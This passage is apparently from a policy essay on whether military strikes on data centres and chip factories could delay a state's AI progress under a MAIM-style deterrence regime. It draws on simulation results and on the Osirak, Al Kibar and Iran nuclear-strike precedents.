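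### Could an attacker keep up the pressure?

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a forum post based on a longer paper, models how long strikes on computing capacity would delay each country's progress towards superintelligence. It starts with a forecast of the chips each country will have and an estimate of how much extra computing capacity speeds up research. It then removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the country reaches the same level of AI. The delays range from roughly one to five years, but the longer ones require enormous attacks.

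Destroying 50–90% of a country's existing AI chips has little effect in the model, because so many new ones arrive each year. If a country's stock doubles annually and an attack destroys 90% of it without affecting factories or deliveries, the country will return to its pre-attack stock in about 11 months. After two years, it will have 78% of the chips it would have had without the attack.

Attacks on the few factories that make and package advanced chips cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long. They work best early, before the country has installed most of the chips it needs, which is also when the evidence of danger is weakest. In the last year before superintelligence, no simulated campaign caused a delay of more than three years.

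The government can also give the surviving chips to its leading developer, and in the model it transfers 90% of them. If the developer had 20% of the country's chips before an attack that destroyed 80% of the total, including 80% of its own, it would have 18% of the original total after the transfer, almost as many as before. A smaller attack could leave it with more chips than it started with.

These results apply to countries that are openly building as many data centres as they can. A covert project under a treaty would have a smaller supply of new chips, so a strike could delay it for longer, but the project could be much harder to find than the several dozen sites in the model. The simulations also show how difficult it would be to disarm a country that left the treaty and used all its chips openly.

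The number of targets also limits how long an attacker could continue. If each site took 10 successful hits and air defences stopped half of the missiles, one round of attacks on 40 sites would use 800 missiles, and monthly rounds would use 9,600 a year. American factories produced hundreds of long-range cruise missiles a year in the mid-2020s. Monthly attacks on one covert facility would use about 240 a year, which is expensive but possible.

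A real war would leave fewer missiles for striking AI facilities, because the attacker would also have to protect its own bases and allies. The Cato Institute's *Thinking Twice about That US-China Superwar* says that six weeks of bombing Iran left the Pentagon "desperately short" of weapons it would need against China. The institute generally opposes American military commitments abroad, so the paper may somewhat overstate the shortage. The paper also warns that if the United States attacked the Chinese mainland during a war over Taiwan, China might attack Hawaii or the continental United States. A strike on a Chinese data centre could provoke the same response.

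China would have even more trouble attacking American computing capacity. According to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, China would have to destroy more sites with a military that is less able to fight far from home. Attacking the factories that supply American companies would also leave fewer chips to smuggle into China. China may therefore be less able than the United States to make the threat that MAIM depends on, at least with conventional strikes.

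### What happened after Osirak and Al Kibar

Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating, and France never replaced it. Supporters of the attack point out that it deprived Iraq of its easiest way to get plutonium, and that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, judged the attack less favourably in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and foreign technicians and inspectors would have monitored it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein approved a secret programme to enrich uranium instead. That route was slower and harder, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

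The new programme was also larger. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said it grew from 400 people to 7,000. Other specialists have questioned his reliability, so the exact numbers may be wrong, but the secret plants that inspectors found after the Gulf War confirm that the effort was huge. The war and the inspections stopped it ten years after Osirak.

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared a wider range of attacks on nuclear facilities in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). They found that strikes can delay a programme, particularly if they destroy something hard to replace. They also warned that an attack may make the targeted government more determined to get a bomb. Iraq illustrates both effects, so people still cite it on each side of the argument.

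Israel's 2007 bombing of the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar is the better example of a strike that worked. There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor, and the North Korean help it had relied on would have been difficult to obtain again in secret. But Syria's civil war began in 2011, so nobody can know whether its government would eventually have tried again.

Israel also made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. It didn't publicly admit to the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so President Bashar al-Assad could avoid explaining to his own people why he had not responded. An attacker might try the same approach with a covert AI facility, whose owner would have its own reasons for keeping quiet. But a treaty coalition would probably have to explain itself to its members, and a large explosion would be hard to conceal in a country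 full of phone cameras.

Iran's case is too recent to show whether the results of an attack last. Fordow has apparently stayed idle, but the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months after the attack. Iran has also refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites, which has made what remains of its nuclear programme harder to monitor.

### Would AI projects recover in the same way?

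An AI project would usually be easier to restart than Syria's reactor project, because its designers and a copy of the weights would probably survive, and ordinary data centres contain the same kinds of equipment. Syria needed a specialised reactor and help from one of the few countries willing to give it. The nearest equivalent for an AI project is its dependence on advanced chips. If a coalition controlled the supply of those chips, a strike could do lasting damage to a state that had no chip factories of its own.

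After a two-year interruption, a bomb still requires roughly the same amount of uranium, but an AI project may need far less computing capacity. Suppose a strike destroys a 38 MW site with 29,000 H100s, and the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of three each year. Two years later, the project could restart with about 3,200 of the same chips and 4.2 MW. Satellites could recognise the original site, but might not recognise one this small. If limits on research slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the replacement would still need about 17 MW.

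Inspectors had access to Iraq's Osirak reactor before it was attacked, and the attack pushed Iraq's nuclear work into places they didn't know about. A strike on a declared data centre could have the same result, especially if other states concluded that declaring their chips would give their enemies a list of targets. Attacking a hidden site would do less damage to inspections, and might encourage other states to declare their chips. A coalition that wanted to preserve inspections would therefore have good reason to promise not to attack sites that remained open to inspectors.
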